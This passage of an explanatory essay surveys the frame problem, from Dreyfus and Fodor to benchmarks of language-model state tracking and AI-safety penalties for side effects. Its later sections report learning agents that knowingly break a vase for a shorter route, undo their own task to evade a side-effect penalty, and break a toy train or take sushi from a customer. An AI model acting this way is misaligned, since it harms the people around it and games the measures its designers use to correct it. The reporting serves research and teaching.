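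### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, attacked the idea of giving a program rules about relevance. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the effects that matter depend on its task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

A designer could write one list of relevant facts for making tea and another for cleaning. The program must then recognise which task it is doing, and it can do so only from features of the situation, such as a kettle on the stove or a cloth in its gripper. But a kettle on the stove only sometimes indicates tea-making, since someone may have put it there to clear the table. To interpret the kettle, the program needs a wider context, which it must again recognise from features. Dreyfus called this "a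 regress of contexts". Gryz illustrates it with a drawing in which the viewer sees two dots as eyes only after recognising a face.

A designer can reply that the regress stops at some context wide enough to cover every task the robot will have. In chess it stops at once, because the rules fix what can matter. Dreyfus's supporters answer that AI's early successes came from closed domains like chess, whereas people cope with new contexts all the time. So the regress argument is weak for a robot confined to one warehouse and much stronger for one that helps around the house.

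Dreyfus concluded that the assumption behind the rules was wrong. Following Martin Heidegger, he held that people mostly act through bodily skill rather than by consulting stored facts. Physics World quotes him as saying that Heideggerian AI would show why the frame problem "doesn't occur". Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, treats the task as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that changes with context.

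Rodney Brooks built robots along these lines that reacted directly to their surroundings. Even Dreyfus thought these robots only sidestepped the problem, because they responded to a fixed set of features. He preferred Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity the brain can settle into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dreyfus never explained how people work out what is relevant when they step back from a familiar activity to think. Skill explains the midnight sandwich better than it explains the bomb on the wagon, a situation R1 had presumably never encountered.

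### Fridgeons and the choice of fluents

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a thing that can change. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if his fridge is switched on at that time. Whenever he turns the fridge on or off, every particle in the universe gains or loses this property.

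In logic, one formula is enough to express that every particle is a fridgeon exactly when the fridge is on. The difficulty is explaining why a designer should not treat being a fridgeon as an ordinary fluent, like colour or location.

Nelson Goodman had described a similar puzzle about induction. An object is "grue" if it is green before a certain time and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time has been green, so the evidence seems to support "All emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "All emeralds are green". But the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after that time. Both induction and the law of inertia give sensible results only for suitable predicates.

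The parcel robot's world can show how badly an unsuitable choice goes wrong. Suppose the designer replaces lampOn with a fluent called match, which is true when red and lampOn have the same value. No information is lost, because each fluent can be defined from the other:

```
match(s) ↔ (red(s) ↔ lampOn(s))
lampOn(s) ↔ (red(s) ↔ match(s))
```

At the start the parcel is unpainted and the lamp is off, so match is true. The robot paints the parcel, and the program applies the law of inertia to whichever fluents it has:

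| | red | lampOn | match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before painting | false | false | true |
| After painting, if lampOn persists | true | false | false |
| After painting, if match persists | true | true | true |

If match is treated as a basic fluent, the law of inertia predicts that painting the parcel switches on the lamp. The correct prediction is that the lamp stays off. Each prediction involves one change among the fluents it treats as basic, so minimizing change doesn't favour the correct one.

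Sperber and Wilson reply that fridgeons are useless because nothing further follows from a particle's being one, whereas someone who learns that food is refrigerated can infer that it will keep longer. This explains why nobody bothers with fridgeons, but it doesn't exclude match, because match and the parcel's colour together imply the state of the lamp. Gryz argues that the puzzle reduces to relevance. The location of an elementary particle is a perfectly natural property and changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon, yet people ignore it too, because it hardly ever matters to what they do.

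Causation gives a better reason to prefer lampOn. The paint acts on the parcel and has no connection to the lamp, whereas match can change only because the colour or the lamp does. A designer who chooses fluents on this basis is using causal knowledge before writing any causal laws.

### Systems that learn what is relevant

Fodor's argument concerns programs that store beliefs as separate sentences, which neural networks don't do. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good, and nobody writes rules about what is relevant. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems avoid the relevance problem, solve it or make it harder to see.

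The argument for avoidance is that a system that never searches its beliefs doesn't need a way to find the relevant ones. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea describes a basic deep network as a large collection of trained dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. He considers this a good model of what people do automatically, but thinks that human-like intelligence needs more, and notes that researchers increasingly supplement such networks. The supplements can bring back the relevance problem, because a language model that writes out a plan and keeps notes again has a store of sentences from which it must pick the right ones.

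In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have largely solved the problem. In his account, living things find what is relevant through values, which he defines as systematic preferences. Evolution has supplied these in layers, from a bacterium's tendency to swim towards food up to human ideas of fairness. A system with intelligence but no values would have too many possibilities to evaluate. Language models avoid this because they learn from human writing, which teaches them human preferences about what deserves attention as well as facts.

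This is a plausible account of where a model's sense of relevance comes from. Heylighen's claim that intelligence can't be separated from values is harder to accept. It rests on the impossibility of evaluating every outcome, and the reply from bounded rationality applies here too, because an agent with an arbitrary goal could also rely on a rough and partial evaluation.

*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes instead that a system gradually learn which factors matter from feedback as it interacts with a physical or abstract environment. It would learn the preconditions of actions in the same way, by trial and error. That may work for common obstacles, but a robot can't learn about bombs on wagons this way.

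The case that networks only hide the problem comes from Dreyfus's tradition. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, examines attention, the mechanism by which many language models weigh the parts of a text. For each word, or piece of a word, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. It multiplies the query with a similar list, the key, for each word it can draw on, which gives a score. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

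```
weight of word j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score k) over all words k
```

Suppose a model processes the word "it" in "The robot pulled the wagon because it held the battery", and gives "wagon" a score of 4, "battery" 1 and "robot" 0. If we ignore the other words, the weights are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so "it" takes most of its information from "wagon". A model has many such mechanisms, each with its own learned standard of relevance.

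Shakeri grants that attention seems to pick out what is relevant without a regress of rules. But he argues that it still calculates relevance, using geometry instead of rules, whereas things are relevant to a person because the person cares how they turn out. A model can assign 60% to one interpretation and 40% to another, but in his view it can't recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability. Bekalp (2025), in *Fenomenolojik Perspektiften Yapay Zekâ*, also criticises AI from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, but targets models of rule-based information processing, so the criticism has less force against learned systems.

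Attention escapes part of Fodor's argument, because a word's weight depends on the scores of all the others and so isn't an intrinsic property of the word. But attention does not meet Dennett's demand that an agent choose what to use without examining everything, because in its standard form it scores every available word, as R2D1 considered every implication. For a text of 10,000 words in which each word draws on itself and the earlier ones, one attention mechanism makes about 50 million comparisons. It finishes in time because each comparison is a short calculation instead of a proof, and the hardware does many at once. These comparisons cover only the text in front of the model. What the model learned in training affects the result through its internal numbers, and attention does not look it up fact by fact.

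Heylighen and Shakeri both hold that present AI systems have nothing at stake in what they do, but they draw different conclusions. Heylighen thinks that preferences borrowed from human text are enough to find what is relevant. Shakeri accepts that the engineering works but thinks that without care there is only calculation. His argument is about whether the success of a robot controlled by a network would be more than calculation, and it gives no reason to expect that the robot would take the bomb along with the battery.

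Whether the robot would leave the bomb behind is an empirical question, and an old objection of Dennett's suggests how to test it. In the 1970s, Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving programs a stock of stereotyped scenes, such as a visit to a restaurant, with lists of what to expect and notice in each. Dennett observed that such programs did well when the world fitted the stereotypes but recovered badly when it did not. A trained network might have learned what matters in general, or it might have absorbed a much larger stock of familiar scenes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar dispute over whether language models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns.

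Familiar scenes can't settle this, because both kinds of network would handle them correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the philosophers' problem to models as a written prompt, but the models may have learned from the many texts that retell the story of the bomb and the wagon. A better test would change one important detail of an ordinary scene, such as the glue under the beer glass, without drawing attention to it.

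## How well language models track what stays the same

A language model has to track the ordinary details of a situation before it can identify an odd one that matters. Researchers test this tracking by describing a small world and a series of actions to the model, then asking what is true afterwards. Much like those about the parcel robot, the questions cover what an action changes, what it leaves unchanged, and whether it is possible.

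### Rewriting the state or reporting the changes

The logical methods described earlier all use something such as a frame axiom, a default or an update procedure to carry unchanged facts forward. Language models have no such mechanism written into them, so any tendency to leave facts unchanged comes from their training.

Suppose the door is open, the lamp is off, and a red parcel is outside. The robot carries the parcel in. A model can describe the result in two ways:

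```
full state:     doorOpen: true, inStore: true, red: true, lampOn: false
differences:    inStore: true
```

To give the full state, the model must repeat three unchanged facts, and it may get any of them wrong. In the domain with 200 fluents, where each action changes three, it must copy 197. If it copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance of copying all 197 correctly after one action and a 14% chance of doing so after every action in a ten-action plan.

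If the model outputs only what an action changes, an ordinary program can apply those changes to a stored state, as STRIPS does with its add and delete lists. Everything the model leaves out stays the same. This prevents errors in copying unchanged facts, but not mistakes about an action's effects. If someone carries a parcel inside and the model fails to account for the label taped to it, the label will still be recorded as outside, whether the model outputs the full state or only the changes.

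### GPT-4 as a simulator of text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, compared the two formats using 31 text games about science and common sense. They gave GPT-4 the current state of a game, an action and, in most conditions, the game's rules, and asked for the next state. They scored the action's direct effects separately from changes that then occur in the environment without further action. For example, an action turns on a sink, and the water then fills a cup in it. A full description of the next state must also include unrelated objects, such as the stove.

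With rules written by a person, GPT-4's accuracy was:

| | Full state | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes something | 77.1% | 68.4% |
| Action changes nothing | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Environment changes something | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| Environment changes nothing | 73.8% | 92.3% |

The cases in which nothing changes come closest to testing the frame problem. GPT-4 only had to reproduce the state it had just received. It failed more than a fifth of the time when it had to write out the full state, and less than half as often when it had to report only what had changed.

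When something did change, the difference format usually made GPT-4 less accurate. The exception was its best score on changes made by the environment, 49.7%, which it reached using the difference format and rules written by a language model. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy usually fell because the format is harder to write. GPT-4 may also have reported no change too often, which would fit the results because it would raise the scores where nothing changes and lower them where something does.

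The model handled most simple yes-or-no properties well, but many of its errors involved properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict the direct and environmental changes in a single step, it more often left unchanged a property that should have changed. When something changed, it predicted at most 59.9% of these combined transitions correctly. At that rate, a ten-step simulation has less than a 1% chance of being correct throughout.

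### Questions about executability and indirect effects

Text games require both knowledge of the world and reasoning about actions. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests the reasoning more directly, using eight domains from planning competitions. The prompt describes each domain's actions in English, so the model doesn't have to know in advance what they do. Each question gives an initial state and a sequence of up to 19 actions. An answer set program computes the correct answers.

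Some questions are about the properties of one object after the actions, and others are about the whole state. Questions about executability require the model either to find the first action in a sequence that cannot be performed or to list every action that is possible at the end. Finding the first impossible action requires tracking which preconditions still hold at each step, so a mistake about an unchanged fact can also make this answer wrong.

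Handa and colleagues also added indirect effects, which the action descriptions do not mention. In the blocks domain, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. If a robot lifts block A off block B, which is on the table, B becomes clear and therefore stable. Some effects in the benchmark depend on chains of up to four such steps.

The models averaged 74% on questions about single objects, 66% on whole states and 59% on executability. When the questions involved the added indirect effects, GPT-4o answered none correctly, and o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI optimized for reasoning, answered 18.4% correctly. These scores are for models from 2024, and there appear to be no published ActionReasoningBench scores for 2026 models.

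### One model call per action

In November 2025, Wu and Liu published a method, ProRAC, that has the model work through the actions one at a time. It uses only a language model, in three stages:

1. The model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state, the action, some examples, and a description of the domain in English. The model checks whether the preconditions hold and then writes the new state of every object.
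3. The model compares the question with the final state, one statement at a time.

This is the opposite of regression because it moves the state forward instead of moving the question back. Asking for the state of every object also makes the model rewrite the unchanged facts at each step. Wu and Liu suggest that the method works because the model has less text to process in each call.

They tested it on three benchmarks, including ActionReasoningBench without the added indirect effects. The table compares it with simply giving the model the problem, in three of the seven ActionReasoningBench domains they used: Mystery, where vehicles use fuel; Satellite; and Visitall, where a robot moves between connected locations.

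| Domain and question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with ProRAC | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, executability | 75% | 90% | 78% | 95% |
| Mystery, effects | 46% | 91% | 52% | 100% |
| Mystery, whole state | 74% | 86% | 76% | 100% |
| Satellite, executability | 76% | 95% | 86% | 97% |
| Satellite, effects | 79% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Satellite, whole state | 67% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
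| Visitall, executability | 69% | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Visitall, whole state | 80% | 53% | 73% | 69% |

Separate calls do not account for all of the large gains on Mystery and Satellite. DeepSeek-V3 also reached 91% on effects in Mystery with a single prompt that included two examples worked step by step. The same prompt raised GPT-4o only to 52%, so the separate calls mattered much more for that model. The smaller GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse with ProRAC. Its score on effects in the Grippers domain fell from 85% to 60%.

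Visitall shows a weakness of rewriting the state. Its initial state lists every connection between locations, and Wu and Liu think that so much text made it hard for the model to find and update the relevant facts. A program with add and delete lists would leave the connections alone, because no action changes them. GPT-4o's score fell from 80% to 53%, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Nearly all the scores on these questions are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were about 15 questions and that the drop was a difference of four answers.

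Wu and Liu read through the wrong answers, both with and without ProRAC, and related the common errors to the three classic problems:

- **Frame problem.** The model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, or failed to change one that it did.
- **Ramification problem.** The model moved a block from the top of another block to the table, but did not record that the lower block was now clear.
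- **Qualification problem.** The model did not recognise that an action's preconditions were satisfied, or added preconditions of its own and judged a possible action impossible.

The comparison between these errors and the original problems is useful but loose. A model that forgets to update an object the action directly affects has made a mistake about what changes, while the frame problem is about what stays the same. The qualification errors are even further from the original problem, because a benchmark lists every precondition and the model wrongly adds others. A robot outdoors should sometimes consider conditions that aren't listed, such as the parcel being frozen to the ground.

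Wu and Liu also found wrong labels in ActionReasoningBench. They corrected these but could not check every question, so small differences between scores on this benchmark may not mean much.

ProRAC passes only the rewritten state to the next call. If the model drops a parcel's colour after the third action, no later call can recover it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar dependence on written text in agents, using pairs of histories in which a file ended up either locked or unlocked. With the reasoning it had written for the same history, one agent moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning written for the other history, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed made a difference in at most two pairs.

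### Results for 2026 models

The most recent evidence on leading models comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a long list of assignments to variables and asks for the final values. It has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Every later assignment repeats the initial value | x = 4, later x = 4 again |
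| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 |
| Two variables exchange values | swap x and y |

Each assignment leaves all the other variables unchanged, and the list doesn't mention them. The same sequences also appear as stories, such as ones about people moving between rooms.

Four leading models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the first two levels. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance by the time the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

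This pattern suggests that keeping track of unchanged values is no longer the main difficulty in such lists. On the first two levels, a variable's final value is the last one assigned to it, so the model can look it up without carrying it through thousands of irrelevant lines. The paper proves that, in an idealized model of attention, a single layer is enough to find the most recent assignment. With swaps, the last line that mentions x may only exchange its value with that of y, which came from an earlier swap with z, so the model has to follow a chain through the history.

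*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how models work internally and reached a similar conclusion. The models it studied collect the relevant facts in parallel at the end, once the question is clear, rather than updating a description of the world as they read. This strategy is sensible except in how it handles removal. The models mark a removed item with a fragile tag that suppresses it globally. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, then confirmed them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

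StateBench leaves out much of what makes actions hard to reason about, because its assignments have no preconditions and the text states every change. Good scores on its easier levels therefore don't show that the 2026 models would identify the indirect effects in ActionReasoningBench.

A language model's performance can also depend on wording, which doesn't affect the answer a successor state axiom gives. Smaller open models did much better when a sequence used the format of a familiar benchmark than when the same sequence described spreadsheet cells.

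Other researchers ask models to predict what an agent will see next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term "language world model" for a model that predicts this from the history and the current action. *From Word to World* (December 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 57% accuracy in a science text game, and 73% after seeing three examples. On a simulated shopping site, the accuracy of models given examples levelled off in the mid-50s. Further training helps a great deal in text games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports about 99% accuracy per step for models trained on recorded transitions from structured games. Even at that rate, a 50-step prediction would be correct throughout only about 61% of the time if errors are independent.

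These scores measure persistence imperfectly because the next observation usually covers only what is in front of the agent. A model that has lost track of a parcel in another room may still get a perfect score.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tried to improve predictions without further training. Their system splits each prediction and the observed outcome into separate facts, such as "the fridge is open", and compares them. When they differ, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake. Each rule has a score that rises when later observations support it and falls when they contradict it, and the system includes a rule in later prompts only if its score is above zero. The system also stores past transitions and shows the model those with the most similar actions.

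Stored examples helped much more than rules. In a household text game, the open model Gemma 4 26B predicted the exact next observation 3.6% of the time without help, 7.5% with the rules, 47% with stored examples of past transitions, and 53% with both. The score without help is very low partly because a correct prediction in different words does not count as exact.

Better predictions did not always lead to better plans. GPT-5.4 mini completed more tasks with the full system than without predictions in only two of four settings. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory before each science task, Gemma's exact predictions fell from 52% to 21%. When they cleared the memory between tasks in a separate planning test, success fell by only about one percentage point. They point out that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action the agent can't correct. The robot's wrong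 record of the spoon's location was the same kind of mistake.

### Writing the action rules as code

Models that make mistakes when rewriting a state can instead describe the action and let a program update the state. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) partly did this for cooking in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*. They trained one model to predict an action's preconditions and another to predict its effects. GPT-4 then added the effects to a description of the kitchen and deleted whatever contradicted them, so everything else persisted. This resembles the possible worlds approach that Winslett criticized, except that a language model decides what counts as a contradiction. It may fail to delete the old location of a spoon when the cup holding it is moved.

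In October 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, removed the model from the update altogether. A language model writes two Python functions for each type of action in a household simulator. One checks the preconditions, and the other changes the state. For the parcel robot, they could look like this:

```
def can_carry(state):
    return state["doorOpen"]

def carry(state):
    new = state.copy()
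    new["inStore"] = True
    return new
```

The function copies the whole state and changes one entry. The colour, the lamp and the door keep their values because no line of code changes them, and the same would be true of 10,000 other entries. McCarthy and Hayes compared actions to assignments in this way in 1969, but here a language model writes the code instead of a programmer.

Xu and colleagues did not ask a model to predict every step because that would take a lot of computation and the model might invent results. The simulator contains hundreds of kinds of objects but only a few dozen types of action, and opening a fridge works much like opening a cabinet. Writing all the functions for the whole experiment took about 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. Searching for a plan used about 120,000 input tokens for a single task, because a model also helped choose which actions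 to consider.

With models from the GPT-4.1 series, the system completed 71% of tasks that involved objects from a held-out list. The best competing method without special training completed 48%, even though it could see the whole environment from the start. On unfamiliar types of task, both completed about 75%. These scores depend on search and exploration as well as the functions, so they don't show how often the functions were correct.

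Code also makes mistakes more consistent. A model that rewrites the state may lose the parcel's colour on one occasion and keep it on the next. If the function for carrying omits the taped label, it leaves the label behind every time. This makes the error easier to find and fix, since one corrected line covers every later use. But the model must still account for the tape when it writes the function, just as a designer must when writing an add list.

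The system does not handle environments that change without the robot acting, or actions with uncertain results. If somebody else shuts an open door, the stored state still lists it as open until the robot observes that it is shut.

### Persistence as a testable constraint

Testers can also check a prediction without knowing how the model produced it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, sets out testable conditions for a model that simulates many steps ahead. One condition, "constraint consistency", requires a predicted future to obey the laws of its domain. For example, two objects in a physical simulation may not pass through each other, and a prediction about software may not ignore an error code or use a function that doesn't exist. With software, a tester can often run the real program and compare the result with the prediction.

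Chu and colleagues also require a simulator's predictions to stay usable over many steps and to respond sensibly when the action changes. A model can meet one requirement and fail another, for example by predicting a lawful future that is the same whatever the robot does.

The same kind of check can test persistence, but laws about single states are not enough. A law that every parcel has exactly one colour permits a prediction in which a red parcel turns blue when the robot switches on the lamp. To rule this out, the constraint must compare successive states:

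```
if the parcel's colour changed, the last action was painting it
```

This is one of Schubert's explanation closure axioms, used to check a prediction rather than derive one. A short program can apply it to every step of a predicted history. As before, somebody has to know all the possible causes. If they miss rain, for example, the check will reject a correct prediction in which rain washed off the paint.

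Large environments have too many facts to write a constraint for each. *MemWM* (2026) proposes a narrower measure, "Structured State Fidelity", which evaluates whether a predicted state preserves the facts critical to the agent's behaviour. This makes testing more practical, but a model can score well while losing facts that matter to someone else but not to the agent's task.

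## Goals that do not say what must stay unchanged

A robot that correctly predicts what its actions will leave unchanged may still break a vase on its way to the store. Predicting a change does not give the robot a reason to avoid it. That reason has to come from the robot's goal, and most goals mention only a few fluents.

### Predicting damage and avoiding it

Sometimes an agent does damage because it cannot foresee the harm. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes an agent that must push a box to a goal location as quickly as possible. Its designer modelled everything that matters for pushing the box but left out what happens to a rug when the box slides over it, so the agent dirties the rug without being able to predict that it will.

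An agent can also cause damage that it correctly predicts. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a robot that Alice asks to go to a purple door. If the robot is rewarded only for being at the door, it takes the shortest path and knocks over a vase, although it is "perfectly aware" that the vase will break.

Better causal laws would help with the rug but not with the vase, because the second robot already has the right law. More intelligence would not be enough either. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner (2022) argues that a very intelligent AI may well know what people wanted it to do, but that what it does depends on the objective it optimizes.

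### Where the analogy with the frame problem holds

Most research on this second failure comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer states the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every disruption. The paper adds in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem.

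Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call the side effects problem a version of the frame problem, because an action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalize all the bad ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, write that the frame problem requires a designer to consider everything an action does not change, while the side effects problem requires a designer to consider everything the agent *should* not change.

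The analogy holds in that both lists are long, but the list of penalties is shorter. The domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents needed 9,850 frame axioms. A reward function would need at most 200 penalties if each fluent matters separately, because a broken vase is equally bad whichever action broke it. Thinking of the fluents and deciding how much each one matters is harder than listing the penalties.

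The analogy fails because the lists are about different things. The law of inertia describes the world, and we can test it by filming an untouched vase to see whether it stays whole. Alice's wish to keep the vase whole is a preference, which we cannot establish by watching the vase's physical behaviour. Correctly assuming that the vase will survive unless something breaks it gives a program no reason to avoid breaking it.

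Leaving something unsaid also has different effects in the two cases. McCarthy's customer who ordered a birdcage could rely on the convention that a bird can fly unless someone says otherwise. Alice relies on a similar convention when she asks a person to go to the door and doesn't mention the vase. A reward function has no such convention, since anything left out of it contributes exactly zero to the reward.

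### What it takes to save a vase

Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 for a delivery and pays 0.1 for each step. It can deliver the parcel in four steps by walking through a vase, or in six by going around it:

| Route | Steps | Stated reward | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 for the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the stated reward, the route that breaks the vase scores 0.2 higher, so any penalty above 0.2 for breaking it reverses the choice. The delivery reward doesn't change this threshold, because both routes earn it. If the vase breaks only half the time, the penalty has to be above 0.4.

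A penalty that works in one room may fail in another. With a penalty of 0.3, the robot breaks the vase if the way around takes four extra steps instead of two. If the only route goes through the vase and staying put gets zero reward, any penalty above 0.6 makes the robot give up the delivery. Giving up is sensible if the vase is an heirloom and the parcel is a catalogue, but not if the parcel contains urgent medicine.

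Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test of this kind on a small grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step, and a box stood in the way. Taking the shortest path meant pushing the box into a corner, where the agent could never get it out, while a slightly longer path left the box movable. A separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracted 10 points for a box in a corner. Across the tests in which the reward and the hidden score differed, two learning agents became good at collecting the reward but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither agent had a mechanism for handling the difference.

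### Penalizing change in general

A designer can add a new penalty after every accident, but only for damage that somebody has foreseen or already seen. Researchers therefore looked for one penalty that covers side effects nobody has listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form:

```
total reward = task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline state)
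```

The baseline is the state that the program compares with the current state, such as the starting state. The deviation measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of this difference relative to the task.

The most obvious way to measure deviation is by distance, such as the number of fluents that have changed. But the result depends on how the world is represented. For example, Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing. Distance also ignores whether the agent can undo a change, so pushing a box one square into a corner may count the same as pushing it one square into the open.

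Another option is to penalize the agent when it can no longer get back to the baseline state. Moving a chair then brings little or no penalty, while breaking a vase brings the maximum. However, the penalty cannot rise any further after one irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, and after that the penalty gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

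Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x, y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. For a current state s and a baseline b, the deviation is:

```
average over all states y of:  max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0)
```

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the room has two vases, each either whole or broken. This gives 40 states. Let R be 1 whenever a state is reachable at all. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all 40 states. Breaking one vase leaves 20 reachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both leaves 10, so the deviation is 0.75.

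The measure is now higher for two broken vases than for one, but each further vase adds half as much as the last. In a room with ten vases, breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would help, but it requires finding out what people value, which the general penalty was supposed to avoid. The exact calculation is also impractical for anything larger than a small grid, because it compares every state with every other.

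### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. The agent does its task but pays for changing how well it could pursue those goals instead. With n auxiliary reward functions, the formula is:

```
R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
```

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. The sum compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

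Suppose the parcel robot has four auxiliary goals, one of which is to put flowers in the vase. It could earn 0.9 for the flowers if it waits but nothing if it breaks the vase, and the other three goals are unaffected. The average change is 0.9 / 4, or 0.225, if we ignore the small changes that walking causes. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.225, which exceeds the 0.2 that the short route saves, so the robot goes around. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is only about 0.11, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

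The designers did not have to tell the robot that Alice likes the vase. The idea is that a robot that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the right one when its designers correct a mistake in its goal. Turner's thesis formalizes this as a game in which the person communicates the true objective only later, so until then the agent should do well on average over the plausible objectives.

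Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for making grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells do not affect the reward, but the side effect score measures how much they differ from how they would have developed without the agent.

They used a single auxiliary goal, which the program generated without any information about the task. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the result with an agent that the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty:

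| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, few green cells nearby | higher | 28% as many |
| Make grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Make grey cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |

An agent with a simple penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. In those tasks hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it, so distance from the starting state is close to what the side effect score measures. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the distance penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

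These results are encouraging but not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects in place, instead of 28%. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Choosing the baseline

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with doing nothing. Other penalties compare the current state with the starting state, or with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The choice of baseline matters because the baseline is supposed to separate changes the agent causes from those that would have happened anyway.

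If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a penalty on relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalized distance from the starting state in a room with a moving toy train. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is.

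Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi there too. But it can lead the agent to undo the benefits of its own task. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back.

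A stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed damage, such as a safe vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt, the program also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

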